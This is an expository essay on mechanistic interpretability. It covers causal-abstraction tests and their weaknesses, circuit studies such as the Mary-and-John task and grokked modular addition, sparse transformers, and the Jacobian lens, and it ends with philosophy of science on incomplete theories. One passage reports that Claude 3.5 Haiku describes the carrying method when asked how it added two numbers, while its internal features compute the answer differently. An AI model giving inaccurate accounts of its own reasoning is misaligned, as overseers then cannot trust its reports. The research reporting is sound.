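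For example, suppose a network has memorised all 1,000 sums of three numbers and never adds anything. Each input produces its own pattern of activations. Researchers can label each pattern with two values, the sum of the input's first two numbers and its third number. The pattern for (1, 2, 3) gets the labels 3 and 3, and the pattern for (4, 5, 6) gets 9 and 6. To replace the first label of (1, 2, 3) with that of (4, 5, 6), researchers need a pattern labelled 9 and 3, such as the one for (4, 5, 3). When they write that pattern into the network, it outputs the memorised sum for (4, 5, 3), which is 12, as the theory predicts.

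The theory that this network adds the first two numbers first would pass all one million tests. The theory that it adds the last two numbers first would also pass if the patterns were labelled differently. Both theories are false, and they pass because the researchers did the adding themselves when they labelled the patterns.

Sutter and colleagues also tested real networks. They took Pythia language models before any training, when the parameters are still random. In the task they used, a sentence names two people and describes one giving something to the other, and the model has to supply the recipient's name. If Mary and John are out shopping and John hands over a drink, the right answer is "Mary". An untrained model can't do this, yet with flexible non-linear alignments, the theory reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. The theory also fitted the smallest trained Pythia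 models, which can't do the task either. On the task of comparing pairs of objects, the theory's accuracy on untrained networks was more than 80%.

Researchers could avoid this result by allowing only linear alignments, but then they might miss variables that a network stores non-linearly. For example, Geiger, Harding and Icard describe small networks that learned to repeat a sequence of symbols and that stored each symbol's position in the size of a pattern of activations and its identity in the pattern's direction. They know of no large pretrained language model that holds a causal variable non-linearly, but Sutter and colleagues think the evidence for non-linear storage in networks generally is strong. A test restricted to linear alignments may therefore reject true theories, while a looser one accepts false ones, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how strict to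 be.

A low accuracy therefore doesn't refute a theory either, unless the researchers know they have tried every reasonable alignment. The network might hold the variable in a form they didn't look for.

### Many explanations of one small network

Even without such contrived alignments, several explanations can fit the same network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on Boolean functions, which turn a few true-or-false inputs into a true-or-false output. The networks were small enough for a computer to list and test every candidate explanation. Many different circuits reproduced a network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. More than one algorithm passed the causal test, and the same algorithm could match different parts of the same network.

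Some of these explanations are compatible. A network might compute the same thing in two places, in which case two circuits can both be real. Two theories can also describe the same process in more or less detail. But the theory that certain units hold the sum of the first two numbers conflicts with the theory that the same units hold the sum of the last two, so at most one of them is right.

These results come from tiny networks, and it isn't obvious whether the problem is better or worse in large ones. A larger network has far more parts that could match a false theory, but it also does many more things, so there are more observations that the theory could fail to fit.

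### The reply that an alignment must generalise

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem of Sutter and colleagues but think it is less damaging than it seems. On their view, a network does implement every theory that can be matched to it by some alignment, however contrived that alignment is, because the alignment specifies which changes to the network will produce the effects the theory predicts. But implementing a theory in this minimal sense doesn't make the theory a good explanation. Besides explaining behaviour they have already observed, people usually want to know what the network will do with new inputs or after further training. An explanatory alignment therefore has to work in cases beyond those researchers used to find it.

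Their example is a machine that decides whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. The theory is that it checks whether each pair matches and then compares the results. Suppose the machine instead computes the answer from all four objects in one step and separately records whether the first two match, but never checks the last two on their own. The last two match exactly when the record and the answer agree, so if complicated alignments between the theory and the machine are allowed, we can construct one under which the machine does check the last two.

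Now suppose the last two objects are arrows instead of faces. If the machine has a part that checks whether the last two objects match, and it can recognise arrows, that part should work for arrows too. If the check exists only in the alignment, there's no reason to expect this. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite experiments in which variables found with linear alignments helped researchers predict how a model would do on variants of a task. For example, a model that can tell whether a price lies between two others in Canadian dollars might have to do the same in Turkish lira.

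This reply is much better than just requiring alignments to be "natural", because researchers can test whether an alignment generalises. They could find an alignment using only the numbers from 0 to 7, then try it on 8 and 9. In the network that memorised its sums, the labels for patterns with smaller numbers give no information about how to label the pattern for (8, 9, 3), so an arbitrary labelling would probably fail.

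One weakness is that a flexible alignment might generalise because it has learned to do the task itself. If an untrained network's activations preserve the input in decodable form, an alignment with enough training could learn to decode the first two numbers and add them, even for new numbers. Researchers could guard against this by trying the same kind of alignment on an untrained network. Sutter and colleagues found that as the network's training progressed, simpler alignments were enough to reach perfect accuracy. If a simple alignment works on the trained network and fails on the untrained one, the structure probably comes from training.

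A second problem is that some networks don't generalise. "It looks the answer up in a table" is a true theory of the network with memorised sums, but it doesn't predict what the network will output for numbers outside the table. A theory should describe the network correctly on new inputs, including those it gets wrong. For language, it's also unclear how far an explanation has to generalise. A theory that works for news reports might fail for poems, and there will always be kinds of text that nobody has tried. Testing only familiar kinds of text could miss such a failure, just as tests below 1000 would have missed the mistake of Wittgenstein's pupil, who added two correctly only up to 1000.

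The reply also changes the question somewhat, from which theory is true to which theories predict well in new cases. Geiger, Harding and Icard say that which alignments are suitable may depend on what we want explained. Someone who wants the true theory must also assume that a false theory would be unlikely to keep predicting correctly. This assumption is often reasonable, especially if the theory is simple and the new cases are very different from the old ones, but it does not prove that the theory is true.

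### Testing the tests

Researchers can check whether a test accepts true theories and rejects false ones by trying it on a system they already understand. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) did this in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, using ten simulated systems, including a gas, a population of predators and prey, and an old computer processor. For each system they wrote a correct theory and some deliberately broken ones, then compared more than thirty ways of scoring theories. Scores based on interventions did best, though not all of them did well, and scores based on how well a theory fits observations were unreliable.

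Interchange intervention accuracy detected the broken theory in only two of six controlled experiments, partly because it measures only the final output. A theory can therefore be wrong about the intermediate steps and still get a perfect score. The method also doesn't test the parts of the system that the theory leaves out. To test a theory that only forty components matter for summarising, someone should disturb the others and see whether the summary changes.

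Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues propose the Causal Abstraction Error, a measure computed by intervening on several variables at once and also disturbing the parts the theory treats as irrelevant. It detected the broken theory in all six experiments and needed only about 30 interventions for most systems. But the researchers supplied the alignments by hand and acknowledge that a sufficiently contrived alignment could still pass.

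Rare errors are much harder to detect. In one experiment, a network ranked the numbers in a list by size, and a false theory was wrong only when the first number was the smallest. In a list of 15 different numbers, this happens one time in 15. The researchers calculated that a 95% chance of detecting the error requires about 2.5 times as many interventions as there are numbers in the list, or about 38 here. An error that affects one input in a million would take millions of random interventions to detect, however simple the network is.

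### What finite experiments can certify

Since researchers can run only a limited number of interventions on a language model, it helps to know which claims those interventions could establish. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, give a general answer. They consider all the mechanisms on which a claim would be false, and ask how much information a single trial provides, on average, for telling the actual mechanism apart from the closest of these. Call this amount *D*. If *D* is zero, no number of trials can establish the claim. Otherwise, a procedure that is certain to confirm a true claim eventually, and confirms a false one with probability at most α, needs on average at least

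log(1/α) / *D*

trials. For α = 5%, the logarithm is about 3, so if each trial provides 0.01 units of information, researchers need at least 300 trials.

Behaviour alone can leave *D* at zero. He and colleagues constructed two small networks, one with loops and one without, that produce the same outputs for the same inputs at the moment an observer reads them. An observer who sees only these inputs and outputs can never tell the networks apart, but one who can also record a single internal unit needs about 17 trials to reach odds of 20 to 1. So looking inside a network can sometimes rule out a rival theory quickly.

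They then tested claims about real language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. A typical claim was that at most two attention heads (components that move information between words) are enough to carry the answer to a question in more than 90% of swaps. They certified 220 of 223 such claims, using 32 to about 45,000 interventions for each.

It is easier to show that a small circuit is enough than that no smaller one would do, because the first takes only one example and the second requires ruling out every alternative. Ruling out all single heads took about a thousand interventions, and all pairs took between 100,000 and 300,000. For larger circuits, the number of alternatives quickly becomes too large to test.

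The common practice of trying a circuit on a batch of prompts and reporting the result is less reliable. He and colleagues considered false claims where the best circuit's success rate was half a percentage point below the threshold. The practice accepted such claims 38% of the time with 100 prompts per circuit, and 16% of the time with 2,000. This is partly because when researchers compare many circuits, one is likely to do well by luck.

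These certificates are strong evidence, but for fairly modest claims. "Two heads are enough to carry the answer on prompts of this kind" is a much weaker claim than "the network finds the answer by this algorithm", because the heads could carry the same answer under several theories of how the network computed it.

### Comparing theories that nobody has stated

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a way to test whether two networks work in the same way without first describing what that way is. Sun and Toneva make variants of each network by changing components that don't matter to the task, so each variant should still work in the same way as the original. Then they check whether a network's activations are more similar to those of its own variant than to those of the other network. The score is 0 if its own variant is always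 closer, and close to 1 if its own variant is closer only about half the time, in which case the networks probably share a method.

To check the test, the researchers wrote six programs that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the programs sort the list and two count. The researchers made 100 networks for each program, and pairs of networks from the same program scored high. Networks from different sorting programs averaged 0.43 with one another and 0.01 with networks from the counting programs. On the task with Mary and John, GPT-2 and Pythia models scored high within each family but averaged 0.13 across families. This agrees with earlier studies, which had found different circuits in the two families.

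If a small model and a large one work in the same way, researchers can study the small one instead. But the test can't show which theory is true of either model. It also measures similarity by how well a linear transformation turns one network's activations into the other's, so it may miss a method that both networks use but store in very different forms.

### Can anyone show that a theory is true?

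For a small enough task, researchers can prove that a theory fits the network instead of just failing to refute it. If the network that adds three numbers passes all million swaps for each variable with a fixed linear alignment, they have proved that the theory is an exact abstraction of the network under that alignment. The proof covers only the inputs they tried, and another theory might also pass.

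Researchers can't try every input for a language task. If a theory passes every one of 10,000 random swaps, they can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 0.03% of swaps of that kind. This would be excellent evidence that the theory is approximately true for those inputs and that class of alignments, but it wouldn't show that the theory is exact, that it's the only one that fits, or that it holds for other kinds of text.

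Researchers don't always word their conclusions this carefully. In a pilot study reported in *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that readers could take about half of them to mean more than the evidence supports. For example, a paper might call certain activations *the* refusal mechanism because changing them makes a model refuse requests. That experiment doesn't show that refusal always depends on those activations, or that no other part of the model can produce it. Joshi and colleagues attribute the mismatch mostly to the field's unsettled vocabulary and don't conclude that the findings are unreliable.

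Experiments on a sample of inputs can strongly support a complete theory of how a network does a language task, but they can't prove it. The same is true of most scientific theories, and it isn't a reason to think that no true theory exists. But networks are unusual in that researchers can run as many interventions as their computing resources allow, and can sometimes choose the ones for which rival theories predict different results. They can even try to make a theory true. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a way to use interchange interventions during training so that the network learns to follow a causal model chosen in advance.

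To test a stated theory in any of these ways, someone must first write it as a causal model. For adding three numbers, this takes one line. Sun and Toneva point out that for complex tasks, it's often unclear how to come up with plausible candidates. A theory of summarising the library report would need variables for things like the main point and what readers already know. It would also have to predict how the summary changes when researchers swap the value of one variable, even though many different summaries would be acceptable.

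## How much of language models' behaviour has been explained?

Researchers have explained nearly all of how one small network adds two numbers, but only a small part of how a large language model writes a sentence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what people know about how they do it, and warns that this gap may widen as models grow. The size of the gap for a particular behaviour depends partly on how researchers measure it.

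### Adding on a clock face

The small network that does modular addition with a Fourier transform has one of the most complete explanations of any trained network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, a tiny version of the type of network behind today's language models. They trained it to add two numbers from 0 to 112, starting again from 0 after 112, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. At first it got only those pairs right, which suggests it had memorised them. Much later in training it began to get the other pairs right too, a change researchers call grokking.

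The trained network treats each number as an angle. For a frequency *k*, the number *a* becomes the angle 2π*ka*/113, which the network stores as a sine and a cosine. It combines the sines and cosines of the two numbers using identities from school trigonometry, such as

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*.

This gives the sine and cosine of the angle for *a* + *b*. The network then scores each possible answer *c* by cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer.

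One frequency isn't enough to separate the right answer clearly from the others. An answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 when the frequency *k* is 14, but −0.99 when *k* is 35. The network adds up the scores for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and only the right answer gets the maximum on all of them.

Nanda and colleagues found that a weighted sum of these five waves accounts for 95% of the variance in the network's scores. Of the 512 neurons in its middle layer, 433 closely follow a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. When the researchers replaced those neurons' activations with the formula's values, the network's accuracy stayed the same. When they removed the five frequencies from the scores, the network did no better than chance.

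That leaves 5% of the variance and 79 neurons unexplained. Much of this remainder is probably noise, because removing everything except the five frequencies from the scores cut the network's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by 70%.

*Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) later reported the same method in a recurrent network, which processes its input one step at a time. According to *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024), some other operations are harder to analyse exactly because they have no known formula for researchers to look for. Nanda and colleagues acknowledged that their analysis took a lot of manual work, and that their measures of progress apply only to small networks on this one task.

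### From an explanation to a proof

If people understand how a network works, they should be able to prove how accurate it is without trying every input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 151 one-layer transformers trained to pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The transformers were right 99.92% of the time on average.

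The explanation is very short. The network gives about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the number one below it, and it copies what it attends to. If the four numbers are 40, 39, 39 and 39, then 40 gets about 53% of the attention, so the network narrowly favours it over 39.

There are only about 17 million possible inputs, so a computer can prove the model's exact accuracy by checking them all, without using the explanation. A proof that used part of the explanation took about four million times less computation and guaranteed an accuracy of 95%. Proofs that used the whole explanation took up to 16 times less computation than that, but the best of them guaranteed only about 70%, and others guaranteed 28% or almost nothing.

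The guarantees are weak because the network deviates slightly from the explanation in many places, and the researchers found no pattern in the deviations. A proof therefore has to assume that they combine in the worst possible way. For example, a thousand deviations of size 1 with random signs typically add up to about 32, but the worst case is 1,000. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, human-understandable explanation for why such deviations don't build up.

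A short theory may describe a network's behaviour very well and still fail to guarantee it, so guarantees may require a more complete theory. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents proofs of such guarantees as a way to grade explanations, because a more faithful explanation should give a stronger guarantee from a shorter proof.

### Choosing between Mary and John

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) explained how GPT-2 small comes to prefer "Mary" to "John" in the task where a model has to say who receives the drink. Their study made the task well known. They believed it was the largest attempt at that point to explain a natural behaviour of a language model from beginning to end.

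"Interpretability in the Wild" studies how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with "Mary". The researchers worked backwards from the output. To test whether an attention head mattered, they replaced its activations with ones from a sentence with three unrelated names and measured how much the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" changed. They then looked for the heads that influenced the ones they had found, and repeated the process. The resulting circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads. Some detect that "John" appears twice, others use this to steer attention away from "John", and a last group copies the remaining name.

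Wang and colleagues proposed three tests of a circuit. The simplest is faithfulness, or whether the circuit does the task about as well as the whole model. They measured performance by the difference between the model's scores for the two names. This difference averaged 3.56 for the whole model, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of Mary. It fell to 3.10, or about 22 to 1, when they replaced the activations of all heads outside the circuit with averages. The circuit therefore achieves 87% of the whole model's average score difference, which is not the same as explaining 87% of its answers.

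This measure also leaves out part of the behaviour. The model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of sentences, but the right name's average probability was only 49%, because other words can also come next. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) puts the model's accuracy at about 80%, probably because it uses a stricter measure. The circuit explains why the model ranks Mary above John, but it explains much less of why the model predicts a name at all. The researchers replaced the outputs of the other heads with averages, which could still carry the information that a name was coming.

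A faithful circuit can also miss half of the mechanism. Suppose that a model contains two identical circuits and that either is enough by itself. Someone who finds only one of them has a perfectly faithful explanation. Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness, which requires the circuit and the whole model to keep behaving alike after someone removes the same heads from both. If *F* is the average preference for the right name, *C* the circuit and *M* the whole model, then

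|*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)|

should be small for every set *K* of heads in the circuit. In the example, let *K* be the circuit that the person found. Removing it leaves nothing of the explanation, but the model still works, so the difference is large.

The third test, minimality, checks for unnecessary heads. Each head in the circuit must affect the model's preference, at least after some of the others are removed. The circuit for Mary and John passed, although removing some heads changed the preference by only about 1% of its original size.

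The circuit failed the completeness test. Its 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so the researchers tried only some of them. Random subsets and whole groups of similar heads gave small differences between the circuit and the full model. But a search that chose heads one by one to maximize the difference found one of 3.09, nearly as large as the model's entire preference for the right name. The researchers usually couldn't make sense of the sets of heads that the search found.

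When the researchers removed all the heads that normally copy the name, the model's preference fell by only 5%, because other heads began to do the same job. The researchers included eight of these backup heads in the circuit, and suspect that the model has them because its training randomly switched off parts of the network. A simpler circuit without the backup heads was about as faithful as the full one, but it was easier to show that the simpler circuit was incomplete.

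The explanation did lead to a successful prediction. Since the model relies on detecting which name appears twice, another mention of Mary should make it choose the wrong name more often. After the researchers inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. They admit that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit, and that they don't fully understand how the model processes these sentences.

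"Interpretability in the Wild" describes a circuit that GPT-2 small uses to choose between two names in a fixed type of sentence. It does not study the model's multilayer perceptrons, which do much of a transformer's computation between one round of attention and the next. The model can still do the task when most of these are removed individually, but not when all those after the first layer are removed together. The circuit therefore omits something essential, even for such a narrow task.

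Later work has also tested whether circuits found on one type of sentence work on others. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports results for circuits that automatic methods found in GPT-2, each with 5% of the model's connections. One circuit, found on sentences with two people, scored 0.07 for faithfulness on such sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three people. The results suggest that an explanation for one type of sentence may not hold for a very similar one, although these circuits are not the one that Wang and colleagues found by hand.

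### Sentences with gaps

*Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) studies sentences with gaps, such as "I know who the man liked". A model should predict a full stop after "liked" in that sentence, but a word such as "him" after "I know that the man liked".

The researchers looked for a single direction in the model's activations that carries this difference. Let **b** be the activations for a sentence without a gap, **s** those for a sentence with one, and **a** the direction. They replaced **b** with

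**b** + (**s**·**a** − **b**·**a**)**a**,

which changes the activations only along **a**. If they had found the right direction, the model would now expect a full stop where it had expected "him".

Across seven constructions in Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters, directions fitted to some constructions also worked on others. In single-clause sentences, this transfer was stronger at every position than transfer to two control tasks, one of which was subject-verb agreement. It was weaker for relative clauses and some embedded questions, and stronger when both sentences were about people or both were about things. The transfer did not seem to extend from single-clause sentences to sentences with two clauses.

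These results cover a wider range of sentences than the circuit for Mary and John, but they explain less about each. The experiments measure how much more likely the intervention makes the expected continuation. This shows that the direction affects what the model predicts, but not how much of the model's behaviour it accounts for or how the model detects the gap. Detecting the gap may take a great deal of computation, and the direction may only carry the result.

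### Tracing one answer at a time

In "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic tried to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model, arrived at individual answers. They replaced the model's multilayer perceptrons with a more readable substitute made up of millions of features, which are patterns of activation that ideally each stand for one recognisable thing. For each prompt, they drew an attribution graph, which shows how active features influenced one another as the model produced its answer.

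For example, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph led from features for Dallas to features for Texas, and from there to "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". *J-Space* (2026), an article about Anthropic's later work, reports that the researchers also traced planning in poetry and circuits shared by several languages.

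Lindsey and colleagues estimated that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They picked the prompts and judged the results themselves, so the figure doesn't measure how much of Claude's behaviour the graphs explain. Even for the successful prompts, they thought the graphs captured only a fraction of the computation. The features don't reproduce the model's activations exactly, so each graph includes some unexplained error. The method also doesn't explain why the model attends to one word rather than another.

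Each graph also covers a single prompt. The one for Dallas suggests that the model has a general way to get from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, but researchers would have to study many such prompts to find out when the model uses it. A summary of the library report might be a hundred words long, with a separate graph for each word.

### Training networks that are easier to explain

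Researchers can train new networks that should be easier to explain than existing ones. In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, almost every unit in a layer connects to almost every unit in the next. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), OpenAI trained transformers in which most of these connections have a strength of exactly zero. The researchers then looked for the smallest circuits that could do certain simple tasks, such as closing quoted text in computer code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it.

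The circuits were about 16 times smaller on average than those in dense models that predicted text about as well. To test whether the circuits were necessary, the researchers removed only the few units in a circuit, and the model became much worse at the task. This is better evidence than faithfulness alone because a model with another circuit for the task would have kept working. The researchers could make a circuit as accurate as they liked by adding more connections, so longer explanations left less of the model's behaviour unexplained.

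*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the connections remaining in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, which isn't true of dense models. But explaining individual connections does not yet provide a theory of what the network does, and the same connection can also play different roles in different circuits.

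These sparse models are less capable than the leading language models, and explaining them doesn't explain Claude or ChatGPT. To address this, OpenAI's researchers have tried "bridges", which are linear maps between the activations of a sparse model and those of an existing dense one. They train the sparse model and the bridges together so that a mix of layers from both models can still predict text. If this works for larger models, researchers could explain a behaviour in the sparse model and then test the explanation in the dense one.

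### The fullest explanations of 2026

A more recent method covers many behaviours of a large model, but only part of each. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic present this method, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). It finds words that a model is ready to use, even if it never uses them. For every word or piece of a word in the model's vocabulary, they calculate which change in a layer's activations would make the model more likely to produce it, now or later in the text. They average this over a thousand texts so that the result reflects the activations' general effect rather than their effect in one sentence.

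The lens converts the activations at a given moment into a ranked list of words. When researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the list included "halfway" and "done" as the model counted, although neither word was in the prompt or the answer. When the model read computer code containing a bug, the list showed that it had detected the bug.

Gurnee and colleagues call the part of the activations that the lens can read the J-space. They argue that it works somewhat like the global workspace in a theory of the brain, where a small amount of information becomes available to many processes at once. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026), an outside commentary, describes the finding as applying to a band of intermediate layers. The J-space seems to matter most for complex reasoning. When it was suppressed, the model could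 still write fluently, parse its input and make many routine inferences, but it struggled with harder problems.

Most of the model's features lie outside the J-space, and fluent writing and parsing, which linguists mostly study, seem to depend largely on those other features. Within the J-space, the basic version of the lens can find only concepts that match a single item in the model's vocabulary, and in roughly the first third of the layers its lists are mostly unreadable. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens captures the underlying structure only approximately and incompletely.

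The lens also shows more about what information is present than about how the model computes with it. Suppose that while Claude summarises the library report, the list includes "budget" and "promise". Researchers could change the activations to test whether these concepts affect the summary, but they still wouldn't know how the model decided that the budget mattered more than the promise.

None of these studies explains all of a large model's behaviour on any open-ended task. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) found that most research addresses only parts of the goal of reverse-engineering a network.

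### Why something is always left over

One reason is that a network can do the same thing in several ways at once. Lindsey and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one set of features estimates the size of the answer while another works out that it must end in 5. The model needs both sets to get 95, so an explanation based on only one would be incomplete. Yet when asked how it got the answer, the model describes the method taught in school, carrying the 1.

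Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, call this parallel mechanisms. They think language models understand some things, in the sense of having internal structures that connect related facts. At the highest level of understanding, a model stops relying on a collection of memorised facts and instead uses a circuit that connects them. But they argue that parallel mechanisms make this understanding very different from that of humans.

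The network that learned modular addition lost a parallel mechanism because its training penalised large parameters. Nanda and colleagues found that it first memorised the training pairs, then gradually built the circuit for addition while still relying partly on memory. Only later did it lose the memorised answers, which needed larger parameters than the circuit did. Without the penalty or something similar, the network never learned to add new pairs.

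A language model has far more to learn, and a general method may never replace the shortcuts that came before it. If a shortcut gives the right word in one sentence in a thousand, training does little to remove it, even after a better method has developed. The model can end up with many heuristics, rules that each work for some inputs. In "Arithmetic Without Algorithms" (2024), Nikankin and colleagues found that several language models do arithmetic this way. One neuron might respond when the answer lies within a certain range, and another when one of the numbers has a certain last digit. The model usually gets the answer by combining many of these rules, none of which is enough alone.

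How much behaviour is left unexplained then depends on how quickly the rules decline in importance. If each rule covered half of what the earlier ones had missed, ten rules would leave only 0.1%. But suppose there are a million rules, and the hundredth most important rule covers a hundredth as much as the first, the thousandth a thousandth as much, and so on. Then the first thousand rules cover about 52% of the behaviour, and the first hundred thousand cover only about 84%. In this invented example, researchers could keep making real discoveries and still have a large remainder. Lillicrap and Kording suspected that Go has the same heavy tail.

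Researchers also lack a complete list of the parts that need explaining. Sharkey and colleagues point out that single neurons and attention heads often respond to several unrelated things, so what a head does in the Mary and John example may be only one of its functions. Features are supposed to solve this problem, and earlier work at Anthropic found millions of them in Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. But Beckmann and Queloz expect that some features won't correspond to any human concept, because training only favours distinctions that help to predict text. They also note that researchers still disagree about whether the usual method finds the features that the model actually uses.

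### A limit of the methods or of the subject?

The figures of 95%, 87% and a quarter in these studies measure different things. The first is a share of the variance in a network's scores, the second compares two average preferences, and the third is a share of prompts for which some researchers felt satisfied. The explained share surely falls as the tasks become richer, but these studies don't show how fast, because nobody has measured the same thing across all of these tasks.

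Some of what remains unexplained is clearly due to the methods. Wang and colleagues did not attempt to explain the multilayer perceptrons in GPT-2, which they left for later. The sparse models also show that a circuit's size depends on the network's training. If a circuit for closing quotation marks can be 16 times smaller in a model that predicts text equally well, much of the larger circuit's complexity doesn't come from the task.

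Other parts of the unexplained behaviour seem to come more from the networks themselves than from the limits of current tools. Gross and colleagues studied a one-layer network on a task that takes one line to state, and still found deviations with no apparent pattern. Better tools might reveal one, but the deviations might also be a by-product of random starting values and of training that stopped when the network was good enough. In that case, there may be nothing to understand about them beyond their size.

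Testing the methods on networks with a known explanation would help to distinguish the two possibilities. Researchers could build large networks around a short theory, add the kinds of redundancy and noise that training produces, and ask others to find the theory without telling them what it is. If the methods missed it, their failure to fully explain language models would be weak evidence that those models have no short theory. If the methods reliably found it but still left much of language models' behaviour unexplained, the lack of a short theory would be the more likely cause.

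Researchers could also usefully measure how the unexplained remainder shrinks as an explanation gets longer, using several methods on the same task in both dense and sparse models. If each new method gave a shorter explanation with the same remainder, as sparse training has done for simple tasks, the earlier explanations were longer than necessary. If very different methods all needed explanations of about the same length to reach the same remainder, and this length kept growing as the tasks became richer, the behaviour itself would probably be hard to compress.

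The unexplained remainder matters only if it affects the behaviour, which researchers can check by removing it. For modular addition, they removed it from the scores and the network did better, so a theory of how the network gets the right answers can ignore that part. In the Mary and John task, removing the other attention heads made the model less certain, and the model cannot do the task without its multilayer perceptrons, which are unexplained. A remainder that looks harmless on ordinary sentences may matter on unusual ones, so researchers would have to test both.

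Even a clear result about today's dense models would not settle whether language tasks have short theories. A network could be too messy to understand even if its task has a short theory, just as a messy program can do something simple. The best evidence for a short theory would be a sparse model that summarised news reports as well as the leading language models and had a complete circuit that people could read. Nobody has produced one. If repeated attempts produced circuits that kept growing as the summaries improved, that would be good evidence against a short theory, though a different way of training might still produce smaller circuits.

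## Must a theory be complete and true to give scientific understanding?

Scientists often understand things through theories that leave out a great deal and that they know are partly false. If people can understand language in the same way, the unexplained parts of a network may matter less than they seem to. Philosophers of science disagree about how much error and omission is compatible with understanding. A bottle of carbon dioxide is a useful example for comparing their views, because two well-known theories describe its pressure and neither is quite true.

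The ideal gas law relates the pressure *P*, volume *V* and temperature *T* of an amount of gas *n*, using a constant *R*:

*PV* = *nRT*.

Physicists can derive it by treating molecules as moving points that take up no space and don't attract one another. For one mole of carbon dioxide (44 grams) in one litre at 300 K, or 27°C, it gives a pressure of about 24.6 atmospheres. In 1873, the Dutch physicist Johannes van der Waals put both omissions right, at least roughly:

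*P* = *nRT*/(*V* − *nb*) − *an*²/*V*².

The constant *b* accounts for the space the molecules take up, and *a* for their attraction. For carbon dioxide, the molecules' size raises the pressure from 24.6 to 25.7 atmospheres and their attraction lowers it by 3.6, which gives about 22.1. The measured pressure is slightly below 22. In 22.4 litres the molecules are much further apart, so the two equations nearly agree, at 1.099 and 1.094 atmospheres.

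Van der Waals's equation isn't true either. It treats molecules as hard balls, and a carbon dioxide molecule is more like a short rod.

### Fitting what people can observe

Bas van Fraassen argued in *The Scientific Image* (1980) that science needs only empirically adequate theories. A theory is empirically adequate if everything it implies about observable things and events is true, including those that nobody happens to observe. He counted as observable only what people could perceive with their unaided senses. A pressure gauge is observable and a molecule isn't, so a chemist can reason with van der Waals's molecules while remaining agnostic about whether molecules exist.

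Van Fraassen requires a theory to be true about everything that people can observe, but not about hidden parts. The ideal gas law is therefore not empirically adequate, because the gauge on the one-litre bottle won't show the predicted 24.6.

He also held that a theory can explain something without being true. On his account, an explanation answers a why-question, and a good answer depends on what the asker wants to know. Someone who asks why the pressure is 22 atmospheres may be wondering why it isn't 24.6, or why it isn't 1. As Ladyman and Nefdt report in *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, he later argued that a model represents something only when someone uses it for a purpose.

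His view is hard to apply to neural networks because it isn't clear what counts as observable. Nobody can see an activation, but researchers can read its exact value and change it, so there is little reason to stay agnostic about it. The theory that a network does modular addition by carrying is adequate if only the sums count as observable, but not if the activations count too.

### What scientists leave out on purpose

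Nancy Cartwright argued in *How the Laws of Physics Lie* (1983) that fundamental laws explain so much because they are simple and general, and that this also keeps them from being true of real things. For example, the law of gravitation gives the force between two bodies, but if the bodies are electrically charged, the total force between them is different. Adding "if no other forces act" makes the law true, but then it applies to hardly anything real. Unlike van Fraassen, Cartwright believed in many unobservable things, such as electrons, because experimenters can use them to produce effects.

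The ideal gas law is similar, since it is exactly true only of an imaginary gas. Making it more accurate requires constants measured for each real gas. Van der Waals's equation needs two, and engineers' reference equations for carbon dioxide have dozens. The reference equations fit the measurements extremely well but give people little sense of why the pressure is what it is. Still, a more accurate theory isn't always less explanatory. Van der Waals's equation is more accurate than the ideal gas law because it includes the attraction between molecules, which is also the main reason the pressure is lower than the ideal gas law predicts.

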